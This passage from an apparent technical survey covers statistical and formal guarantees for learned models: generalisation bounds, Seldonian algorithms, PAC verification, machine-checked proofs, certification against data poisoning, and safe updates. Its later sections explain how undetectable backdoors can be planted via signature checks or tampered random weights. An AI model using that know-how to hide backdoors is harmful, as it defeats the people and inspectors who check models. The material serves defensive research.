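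$$\text{error}(Q) \;\le\; \text{training error}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The KL term measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. Suppose $P$ gives $2^{20}$ models equal probability. If training settles on a single model, the term is $20 \ln 2$, as in the formula for uniform convergence. If it settles on $2^{15}$ models that all do well, the term is only $5 \ln 2$. A network whose weights can change somewhat without hurting performance therefore gets a better bound than one whose weights must be exact. However, the bound covers a random draw from $Q$, not any one network.

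In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach on networks with hundreds of thousands of weights that sort handwritten digits into two groups. They proved that one network's error was at most 16%, and its error on test images was about 3%. The bound was loose, but most earlier bounds for networks of this size exceeded 100%. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a related method, which gives looser bounds for models with a larger compressed size, to obtain bounds better than random guessing for language models with up to 70 billion weights. Their bounds concern how well a model predicts the next piece of text on average, which is very different from what most safety specifications require.

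Some researchers have given up on using theoretical bounds in practice. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a certificate that a model's owner correctly computed a score from the final model. A low score counts as evidence that the model will do well on new data, but the certificate does not prove that a low score leads to a low error.

Stability bounds are based on how much the result of training depends on any single example. If replacing one training example changes the loss on every input by at most $\beta$, then the expected gap between training loss and true loss is at most $\beta$. An algorithm that outputs the average of 1,000 labels between 0 and 1 is very stable, since replacing one label moves the average by at most 0.001. Gradient descent is also stable when it takes few small steps. For neural networks, however, the general bounds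 grow with the number of steps and are usually too large to be useful for long training runs.

### What an average leaves out

Each of these bounds concerns average error. If another aircraft is directly ahead in one case out of a thousand, a collision-avoidance network with an error rate of 0.1% could give the wrong advice in every such case. A proof about the trained network, like those in the previous section, would rule out such a failure.

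To show with 99% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about 4.6 million independent tests without a failure. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso still argue that specifications for neural networks should be probabilistic. Because training is random, they argue, a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input, and one that fails only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. They suggest analysing the network's structure to reduce the number of samples needed. Their view makes sense when inputs arise by chance, but not when an attacker is looking for a bad input to use, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

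The bounds also assume independent examples from one unchanging source. A minute of video may contain more than 1,060 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the video provides much less information than 1,060 separate scenes. In the one-weight example, the users' reactions changed the data source with every update, so a bound computed from the first batch would not have applied to the second.

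### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Another property often matters more than accuracy. The probabilistic constraint that Thomas and his co-authors proposed in 2017 lets the user choose that property, and *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents working algorithms that satisfy the constraint. The paper calls these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable.

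The algorithm splits its data in two. A step called candidate selection uses one part to find a model that performs well and looks likely to pass the safety test. The safety test uses the other part to compute an upper limit on $g$ for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model; otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The split keeps the price low. The candidate is already fixed when the safety test begins, so the test needs a bound for one model instead of a whole class. Suppose a harmful kind of mistake may occur in at most 10% of cases, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Because only an underestimate of the harm matters, the safety test can use the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of

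$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the measured rate. With 1,000 test cases the margin is 0.039, so a candidate passes if it makes the mistake in at most 6.1% of them. With 100 cases the margin is 0.122, and even a candidate with no mistakes fails. An algorithm that uses this test can't return any model until it has 150 test cases.

The guarantee counts "no solution found" as acceptable behaviour, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit the share of returned models that are unsafe. If every candidate were unsafe, up to 5% of runs could still return one, and every returned model would be unsafe. Experiments therefore have to show how often the algorithm returns a model, as well as how often it returns an unsafe one. The guarantee also covers only a single test, so it no longer holds if a developer keeps trying new candidates on the same safety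 data.

Thomas and colleagues reported three experiments. In the first, algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

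In the second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. The Seldonian algorithms needed a reasonable amount of data to return a solution but lost little accuracy.

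The third experiment was the simulated insulin treatment. The standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies after one to five months of simulated data. No failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure rate in this simulator is below about 1.5%. It is not evidence about real patients, and Thomas and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for clinical use.

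Quasi-Seldonian algorithms produced both the grade predictions in the first experiment and the insulin policies. These algorithms replace Hoeffding's inequality with tests such as Student's $t$, which need less data but rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely many samples. The 95% figure in those two experiments is therefore approximate rather than proven.

### A property that no model can have

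The Seldonian safety test examines one candidate. Such a test would be pointless for properties that belong only to the algorithm. The best known of these is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation on many people's data.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. An algorithm is differentially private with budget $b$ (papers usually write $\varepsilon$) if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

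$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{b} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Many practical versions add a small constant to the right-hand side. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The condition must hold for every pair of data sets, so, unlike a PAC bound, it doesn't assume independent examples or a fixed source.

If an algorithm averages 1,000 people's labels, each between 0 and 1, changing one person's label shifts the average by at most 0.001. If the algorithm then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, bell-like curve with a sharp peak) of scale 0.01, changing that label can make any result more likely by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 10.5%.

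If the algorithm returns 0.52, nobody can tell from that number whether the algorithm is private, because one that published the first person's label could have returned 0.52 too. Privacy depends on what the algorithm would have returned on other data. For the same reason, a deterministic algorithm can be differentially private only if it ignores its data completely.

To train a neural network privately, developers limit how much each example can contribute to a gradient step and then add noise to the step. Each step and each update uses some of the privacy budget, and these amounts add up. Ten updates from the same records with a budget of 0.1 each have a total budget of at most 1, so one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. Differential privacy also limits overfitting, because a private algorithm is necessarily stable. But an algorithm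 that returned pure noise would be perfectly private, so privacy does not ensure that the model is accurate or meets any other specification.

### Checking a model with less data than it took to learn

A client who buys a model may want to know whether it is close to the best of its kind. The seller could prove cryptographically that it ran the promised training program. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that this would not show that the model is close to the best, because the training data may have been skewed, and honest training can also produce a poor model.

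"Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning" proposes PAC verification, in which a verifier with a small sample of its own data exchanges messages with a prover it doesn't trust. If the prover is honest, the verifier must accept a near-optimal model with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the prover cheats, the verifier may accept a model that isn't near-optimal with probability at most $\delta$, no matter how much computing power the prover has.

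Measuring the model's own error takes only about a thousand examples. It is harder to find out how well the other models in the class would do. An error of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on the lowest error any model in the class can achieve.

The prover can help by supplying evidence that no model does better. Consider models that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. Suppose that 15% of cases lie below 0.4 and have the answer "yes", while another 15% lie above 0.6 and have the answer "no". A threshold low enough to get any of the first group right gets the whole second group wrong, and any higher threshold gets the whole first group wrong. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 15%, and a model with exactly that error is optimal. The verifier only has to check the two percentages, which takes a modest sample.

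Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models made of $d$ thresholds side by side. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, while verifying it takes roughly $\sqrt{d}$, if the client accepts up to twice the best possible error plus $\varepsilon$. They also construct a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the saving is at most quadratic when the verifier has only random examples. Suppose the class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way. Some model in the class is then perfect if each input has a fixed label, but no model does better than 50% if every label is a fresh coin toss. The verifier can tell these cases apart only by drawing the same input twice and comparing the labels, which takes about $\sqrt{d}$ draws, for the same reason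 that 23 people have an even chance of including two with the same birthday. With a million inputs, an even chance of a repeat takes about 1,200 draws. They also matched this limit for models made of $d$ intervals, without the factor of two.

Verification can also work with a simpler kind of data than learning seems to need. Some classes of functions seem hard to learn without asking for the labels of chosen inputs. In another protocol, the verifier has only random examples, so it asks the prover for these labels. It mixes in some inputs whose labels it already knows, so that it catches a prover that lies too often. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols and applies them to further classes of yes-or-no functions.

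These protocols require the seller to answer every client. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes that requirement for algorithms that learn from averages over the data, such as gradient descent, which uses the average slope of the loss at each step. The seller publishes the model with all $k$ averages used in training. The client reruns the algorithm with those averages to find out what quantity each one measures, then checks them all against a single sample of its own.

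The formula for uniform convergence gives the amount of data needed, with $k$, the number of answers, in place of the number of models. Checking a million answers to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes 3,823 examples. The seller needs far more examples, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, because each of its questions depends on the answers to earlier ones.

If the client accepts, the result is valid for the client's own data source with high probability, even if the seller trained on different data. Most statistical guarantees fail without warning when the source changes. But "valid" means only that the algorithm could have legitimately produced this result on the client's data, so any weakness of the algorithm carries over to the result. The scheme reduces the data the client needs but not the computation, because the client has to repeat the algorithm's steps. It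 would also be unwieldy for a large network. One gradient step for a network with a million weights requires answers to a million questions, and the certificate has to contain them all.

### What computers have checked

These guarantees depend on mathematical proofs, and published proofs can be wrong. Tassarotti and colleagues compared three standard textbooks on a two-dimensional version of the blood-test result. Each either gave an incorrect proof or omitted what turned out to be the hardest part.

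The mistake is in the step that assumes some interval contains exactly a share $\varepsilon$ of the population. Suppose half the patients have a protein level of 0, half have a level of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. An interval that ends at the threshold contains either half the population or nobody, so none contains exactly a quarter. The fix is to choose the interval's starting point so that the interval contains at least $\varepsilon$ of the population with that point included and at most $\varepsilon$ without it. The theorem still holds, but many readers had missed the error.

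Tassarotti and colleagues therefore wrote their proof in the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean guarantees the formal statement, but readers have to check for themselves that the printed one matches it. The article gives the required number of examples as $\ln\delta / \ln(1-\varepsilon) - 1$, which is one fewer than the argument supports. For $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ and $\delta = \tfrac14$, the formula gives one patient. If protein levels vary continuously and everyone is sick, one patient gives an error above one half in half of all cases, not a quarter. The Lean version probably counts examples from zero, which would explain the discrepancy.

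They verified an algorithm on paper, which compares exact real numbers, something no computer can do in general. Most machine-checked learning theory also deals with algorithms on paper, though its scope has grown quickly. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers a version of uniform convergence that measures a class by how well it can fit random labels. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) then formalised the tools behind sharper bounds, in about 30,000 lines of Lean.

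Claude Code wrote the detailed proofs for *AI4SLT* while people planned the strategy and supervised, which took about 500 hours. Lean checks the proofs independently, so readers, unlike users of Vibecheck, don't have to trust the AI's work. They still need to read the definitions and theorem statements.

Machine-checked proofs may also not cover later additions to the work they support, just as a certificate may not cover later versions of a model. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of its main upper and lower bounds, but they do not cover an extension that was added later.

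For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the CertRL project used Coq, another proof assistant, to prove that two classic methods converge to the best policy. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly updates its estimate of how much future reward each situation offers. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, every round reduces the largest error by at least 10%, so 44 rounds reduce it by at least 99%. This assumes that the algorithm is given a correct model of the environment. In 2025 Shangtong Zhang used Lean to prove that Q-learning, which learns from experience instead, converges. That theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many steps, so it gives no guarantee about the policy after any particular number of steps.

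Bagnall and Stewart's system, MLCert, came closer to running software. It lets a developer write a learning algorithm in Coq, prove a bound on its error and convert it into an executable program. They did this for the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They trained the digit network outside Coq, using Google's TensorFlow. The theorem still applies, because uniform convergence doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose its model. But the guaranteed 53% also depends on the measured training accuracy, and a small unverified program fed the images to the network during that measurement.

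## Proofs that cover every permitted training run

Statistical guarantees assume that training examples are drawn at random from some source, and this assumption fails when someone tampers with the data. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or inserts training examples so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make models misclassify chosen examples.

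A developer who fears this can try to prove the strict form of the claim about a learning algorithm, which covers all permitted data. She doesn't know which of the examples she received are false. But if the attacker altered at most ten, the clean data set is within ten changes of hers, so a proof about every data set within ten changes covers the clean one too. If all of these data sets lead to the same prediction for some patient, the attacker didn't influence that prediction.

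### Tracking every weight that training could reach

Training on each possible data set is rarely feasible. With 100 yes-or-no labels, there are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of them, and each would need its own training run. If the attacker can also shift measurements slightly, there are infinitely many possible data sets.

Abstract Gradient Training, the method that Sosnin and colleagues developed, instead treats training as a dynamical system, much as a verifier treats an aircraft in a control loop. The weights are the state, each gradient step moves them, and the method keeps track of the set of weights that training could have reached. Write $\mathcal{T}(D)$ for the permitted variations on the data set $D$, and $\Theta$ for the final set. Then

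$$A(\tilde D, r) \in \Theta \;\text{ for all } \tilde D \in \mathcal{T}(D)$$

If every $\theta$ in $\Theta$ meets the specification, so does every model that training on permitted data could produce. The reverse doesn't hold, because $\Theta$ may also contain weights that no permitted data set leads to. Finding a $\theta$ in $\Theta$ that violates the specification therefore doesn't show whether permitted training could produce a model that violates it.

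The user decides which changes to permit. In the 2025 version of the method, Sosnin and colleagues allow for an attacker who shifts up to $n$ examples by a limited amount, or who replaces up to $n$ examples with anything. They also allow for the removal of up to $n$ examples, which matters when people ask a company to delete their records. If a prediction provably stays the same whichever $n$ records are removed, the company could keep giving that prediction as requests come in and retrain later.

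The simplest version stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight, so $\Theta$ is a box. At each step, the method passes ranges forward through the network, as a verifier for a fixed network does, except that the weights are ranges as well. It then passes ranges backward to bound the slope of the loss for each example. Next it bounds the average slope over the batch, which is the group of examples used in that step. For each weight, it assumes that the attacker picked the $n$ examples that could do the most damage. If the average slope for a weight lies between $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, the new limits for that weight are

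$$\theta_L^{\text{new}} = \theta_L - \alpha \Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U^{\text{new}} = \theta_U - \alpha \Delta_L$$

A replacement example could have an arbitrarily large slope, so no finite box would be wide enough to cover every replacement. The developer therefore has to change the training algorithm to clip each example's slope to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Replacing one example in a batch of $b$ can then move the average slope by at most $2\kappa/b$.

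After training, the method passes a test input through the network using the final weight ranges. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, all the models in the box make the same prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of test cases that all of these models provably get right. With simple intervals, the procedure usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

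### Why the box keeps growing

The one-weight model shows the main weakness. Suppose that every training example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.4$, that $w$ starts at 0.4, and that the learning rate is 0.1. The attacker may move each label by up to 0.1. Each step gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,w + 0.2\,y$$

Since $y$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, $w$ can never leave that range, and every run meets the limit of 0.5.

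In a real run, a high weight has a high slope, which pulls it back down. The interval method doesn't account for this, because it combines the highest weight with the slope that belongs to the lowest one. If $w$ is within $r$ of 0.4, the slope $2(w - y)$ is within $2(r + 0.1)$ of zero. Subtracting the slope's range, scaled by the learning rate, from the weight's range puts the new weight within $1.2r + 0.02$ of 0.4, whereas the true distance is at most $0.8r + 0.02$.

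| Steps | True range of $w$ | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 to 0.420 | 0.380 to 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.351 to 0.449 | 0.327 to 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.341 to 0.459 | 0.293 to 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.311 to 0.489 | −0.119 to 0.919 |
| 20 | 0.301 to 0.499 | −3.33 to 4.13 |

The intervals prove the specification for three steps and fail at the fourth. Larger batches help because they dilute the attacker's influence. With one altered label in each batch of 100 examples, the proof holds for 25 steps. The hundredfold dilution extends the proof only about eightfold because the excess grows by 20% with every step.

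A further problem for networks with many weights is that the method picks the worst $n$ examples separately for each weight, though a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that, for these reasons, useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers normally use.

### What interval bounds have certified

The experiments reflect these limits. One trained a network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons on two million records of household electricity use, in one pass with batches of 10,000. The bounds on the error stayed informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every example in a batch, but they were looser for wider or deeper networks.

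For handwritten digits, the researchers reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained a linear model for three steps, each using all 60,000 images. They compared the results with Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. Each altered example can affect only one model, so $n$ alterations cannot overturn a lead of more than $2n$ votes. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees at every attack size, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. A developer who is free to choose her training algorithm may well get stronger guarantees by picking one that makes proofs easier than by analysing the one she already has.

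With larger networks, the researchers considered attacks only on the training of the last layers. In one case, they trained a small convolutional network on retinal scans without the rarest disease, then retrained its final dense layer with that disease included. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch. The certification assumes that the first round of training was trustworthy. Even without poisoning, changing test images by 0.009 per pixel lowered the certified accuracy to below 50%.

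They also carried out some attacks. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, while the boxes were much wider. A cleverer attacker might have got further, so this alone doesn't show how loose the boxes are. A smaller experiment does. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points for 14 steps and allowed one flipped label, so they could simply train a model for every possible flip. They then bounded the weights in several ways and added up the widths of the ranges:

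| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact within each step, box between steps | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact over blocks of five steps | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact over all 14 steps | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The last method gave the true range for every weight. Compared with these ranges, the intervals were about 22 times too wide. More than half of the excess width remained when a solver handled each step exactly but kept only a separate range for each weight between steps.

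### Exact reasoning about training

A box loses information about how weights vary together. If every permitted data set moves two weights up or down in step, the reachable pairs lie on a diagonal line. The box around that line also contains corners where one weight is high and the other low.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) still has this loss between steps but avoids it within each step. It describes the data, the network, the slopes and the update as constraints, and a solver finds the smallest and largest value each weight could take. The constraints preserve the link between a weight and its slope, so the ranges can shrink as well as grow. In the one-weight example, this method would give the true range at every step.

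Their tests used small data sets and small networks. On Two-Moons, a set of points in two interleaved half circles, they let the attacker shift every training point by up to 0.01. MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the 2024 version of Abstract Gradient Training and 71.5% for FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same team. When the limit was 0.001, all three certified about 82%, so MIBP-Cert's extra precision helped only against the stronger attacker.

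Constraints can also describe ordinary errors in data. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 people over 50, and asked what would happen if some respondents had rated their mental health one level too high. They proved that 91.5% of the predictions would be the same whichever respondents had done so. But the model was right only 56% of the time even if the survey was accurate, so many of the predictions proven to stay the same are wrong.

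The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the attack. In the first two steps of one test, the solver explored 4 branches when the batches and shifts were small, and 174,552 when both were ten times larger.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the boxes and put the changes to the data, the whole training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a real attack that the developer can reproduce, and the solver's upper limit on the damage is a certificate. When the damage from an attack it has found equals that limit, the developer knows exactly the most harm any attack could do. With unlimited time the method is complete as well as sound, and if time runs out, the upper limit is still valid.

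Sosnin and colleagues claim exact certification only for small, linear models. Every model they tested had a single linear layer and about ten weights or fewer, and the training sets had 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 points, the solver found the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels, but not for six. Allowing a sixth flip raises the number of possible combinations from 79 million to 1.3 billion. On a data set of 320 diabetes patients, the worst attack on 50 labels made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. Earlier methods could not certify any test prediction in these settings, because each altered example has more influence in a small data set.

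### What "every permitted run" leaves out

All of these certificates fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training settings, though the attacker may know them. In the notation $A(D, r)$, the data $D$ vary while the random choices $r$ stay the same, so "every permitted run" means every permitted run with a single random seed.

The set of permitted runs can be much smaller than the set of all runs of the algorithm. In the one-weight example, every run from $w = 0.4$ meets the specification. If a different seed started the weight at 0.6, the first step would move it to between 0.54 and 0.58, above the limit.

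A developer can make the claim cover more training runs by starting with a range of values for each weight. To cover every order of the examples, she can assume at each step that the batch contains the worst examples in the whole data set. Sosnin and colleagues note that both changes take more computation and loosen the bounds, which is a serious problem for interval methods because their bounds are already loose.

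Abstract Gradient Training counts altered examples per batch. With 100 batches and ten permitted alterations in each, the certificate covers 1,000 alterations if they are evenly spread, but only ten if an attacker can put them all in one batch.

Finally, next month's data are usually not a slight alteration of this month's, so a system that trains on them needs a new certificate.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

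These methods need the training data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, so someone who receives only the finished weights has to inspect the model itself. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that for some kinds of model, inspection can't feasibly detect a backdoor if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets whoever planted it change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

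The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered model checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it, and gives a wrong answer if they do. Nobody can feasibly produce such an input without the key, so an inspector who can only run the model will not find any input where it differs from the original. This requires only that secure signatures exist, which most of cryptography already assumes. However, an inspector who can read the model's code could spot the signature check.

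Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors gave a second construction that survives even that. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it, then trains honestly on honest data. Moving an input a little way in the secret direction changes the output. To tell the two distributions apart, an inspector would have to solve continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly. They also gave a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

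The theorem implies that any fast, sound verifier asked to prove that a model resists small changes to its inputs must return "don't know" for nearly all honest models of this kind. Suppose such a verifier could often prove this resistance for honest models. It could never prove it for a backdoored model, because a backdoored model isn't resistant. A proof would therefore show that the model was honest, which would give the inspector the test that the theorem rules out. A complete verifier could still find the backdoor, but it might need an astronomical amount of time.

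The theorem does not show that every backdoor in every network is undetectable. An ordinary attacker may leave traces, and the second construction covers only simple kinds of network. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and language models, but assumed that the developer scrambles the model with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation before releasing it.

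The theorem rules out a general, efficient inspection method that could clear any model of unknown origin. Abstract Gradient Training would not solve this problem, because it takes the starting weights as given. A proof that no altered label could change a prediction can be valid even if the model's random starting weights hide a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to protect against a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not remove it, because the 2022 paper also shows how to build backdoors that survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to the input can help, but only if the noise is large enough to mask the attacker's alteration, and the user doesn't know how large that alteration is.

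In 2024 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan found a more reliable defence for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer is always $3x$, in arithmetic that wraps around to zero at 101. A model answers correctly for 100 of the 101 possible inputs but has a backdoor at $x = 17$. To get the answer for 17, the user picks a random number $z$, asks the model about $17 + z$ and about $z$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This gives $3 \times 17$ unless one of the two questions hits the backdoor, which happens for only two of the 101 values of $z$. By repeating this a few times and taking the most common result, the user almost always gets the right answer without learning where the backdoor is.

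The defence works whatever the attacker did to the model, because the correct answers follow a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors proved that versions of it work for tasks whose answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or combinations of a few periodic patterns. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or answering questions has such a structure, so a careful buyer of a model for those tasks would want evidence about how it was trained.

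### Proving that the training took place

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such evidence, which they called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier then repeats some of the training between saves and checks that it leads to the saved weights. Because computers round differently, the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. Other researchers later forged records that passed, partly by exploiting this tolerance.

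Zero-knowledge proofs of training replace the spot checks with cryptography. The trainer commits to a data set and proves that the stated program turned it into these weights, without revealing the data or the weights. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof was smaller than two megabytes and a verifier could check it in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step on 16 images. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

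A proof of this kind establishes that $\theta = A(D, r)$. It does not establish $\varphi(\theta)$, since a correctly run program can still produce a bad model. A reachable-set certificate has the opposite gap, because it can't show that these weights came from the procedure it covers. Together they are enough:

$$\theta = A(\tilde D, r) \;\text{ with } \tilde D \in \mathcal{T}(D), \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(A(D', r)) \;\text{ for all } D' \in \mathcal{T}(D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varphi(\theta)$$

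If the specification doesn't cover backdoors, the buyer also has to know where $r$ came from. In the second construction of 2022, the trainer tampers only with the random starting weights, and so could follow the stated program exactly, prove having done so, and still plant a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no one party controls the result.

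## Keeping a guarantee while the model is updated

A certificate for a training run covers variations on one known data set, but a system that keeps learning in service needs a guarantee that still holds after it trains on data nobody has collected yet. Its developers can verify every new version before release, choose in advance a region that the weights must stay within, or let the learner change freely and verify a separate component that restricts what the learner can do.

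### Reusing the old proof

Most updates change a network's weights slightly but not its architecture, so much of the old proof may still be useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that takes advantage of this.

A branch-and-bound verifier produces a tree of cases. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the proof is finished when the bounds at every leaf are tight enough to prove the property. After the model is updated, IVAN starts the new proof from those leaves.

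The earlier network, $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - a\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has inputs between 0 and 1 and must keep $y$ at or above −0.5. At $a = 1.2$, the linear bound for the whole input region is −0.6, which is too low, so the verifier splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ and proves both cases, computing three bounds in total. If an update moves $a$ to 1.4, a verifier that starts from scratch gets a bound of −0.7 for the whole region, which is again too low, and has to split. A verifier that starts from the two cases computes only two bounds, which show that the lowest outputs are 0 and −0.4.

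This reuse can't produce a false proof, because the two leaves together cover every input whatever the weights are, and IVAN computes a new bound for each leaf. At $a = 1.6$, where the specification fails, the second leaf leads to a counterexample.

IVAN also trims the tree first, removing splits that barely improved the bounds and prioritizing those that worked well. In the paper's example, a fresh proof requires computing nine bounds, reusing the leaves requires five, and using the trimmed tree requires three. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, it was 43 times as fast. IVAN was compared with verifiers from 2021 or earlier, so the gain over today's tools could differ.

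IVAN doesn't handle control loops. If its 3.8-fold speedup also applied to the quadrotor controller that updates its weights every ten seconds, CORA's proof would take about 9 seconds instead of 33 and would finish just before the next update. CROWN-Reach's proof would still take 15 minutes.

In 2021 Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan proposed conditions under which a developer has to analyse only part of the updated network. One idea uses the ranges that the old proof recorded for each layer. If an updated layer still maps the range before it into the range after it, the rest of the old proof stands. Their conditions also apply when the specification has grown, for instance because a car has received inputs outside the region that the old proof covered. They tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose network computed the next waypoint from a camera image.

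Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks' outputs. When $a$ moves from 1.2 to 1.4 in the example, the output changes by $-0.2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which lies between −0.2 and 0. The old network's output never went below −0.2, so the new one's never goes below −0.4. Bounding the two networks separately and subtracting the results would show only that the change lies between −2.4 and 2.2. In 2020 Brandon Paulsen and colleagues built ReluDiff on this principle and reported that it was several orders of magnitude faster than general verifiers when comparing a network with a compressed copy of itself.

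The method also helps when people trust the old network but nobody can write down a full specification. But the new network then inherits the old one's faults, and the permitted differences add up if each version is compared only with the one before.

### A region that no update may leave

Verifying after each update can end in a rejection, by which time the developer has already paid for the training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to settle the matter beforehand. They call an update mechanism $M$ δ-safe if

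$$\text{for all } D': \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[e(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\, x,\, y)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $D'$ is the new data, $M(\theta, D')$ is the change that training makes to the weights, and $e$ measures error on the old task, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. $\delta$ is now the highest acceptable average error, no longer a probability of failure. The new data can be anything, including data that an attacker chose. The definition doesn't require success on the new task, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is $\delta$-safe as long as the current weights have an average error of at most $\delta$ on the old task.

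The developer can get a more useful mechanism by computing a locally invariant domain, which is a connected region that contains the current weights and in which every point meets the limit. If training proposes weights outside the region, the developer replaces them with the nearest point inside it. This makes any training algorithm δ-safe. For the one-weight model, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 was one such region, and clipping moved any weight outside it to the nearest endpoint.

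A larger region generally leaves the model more room to learn. Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly search for a large box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

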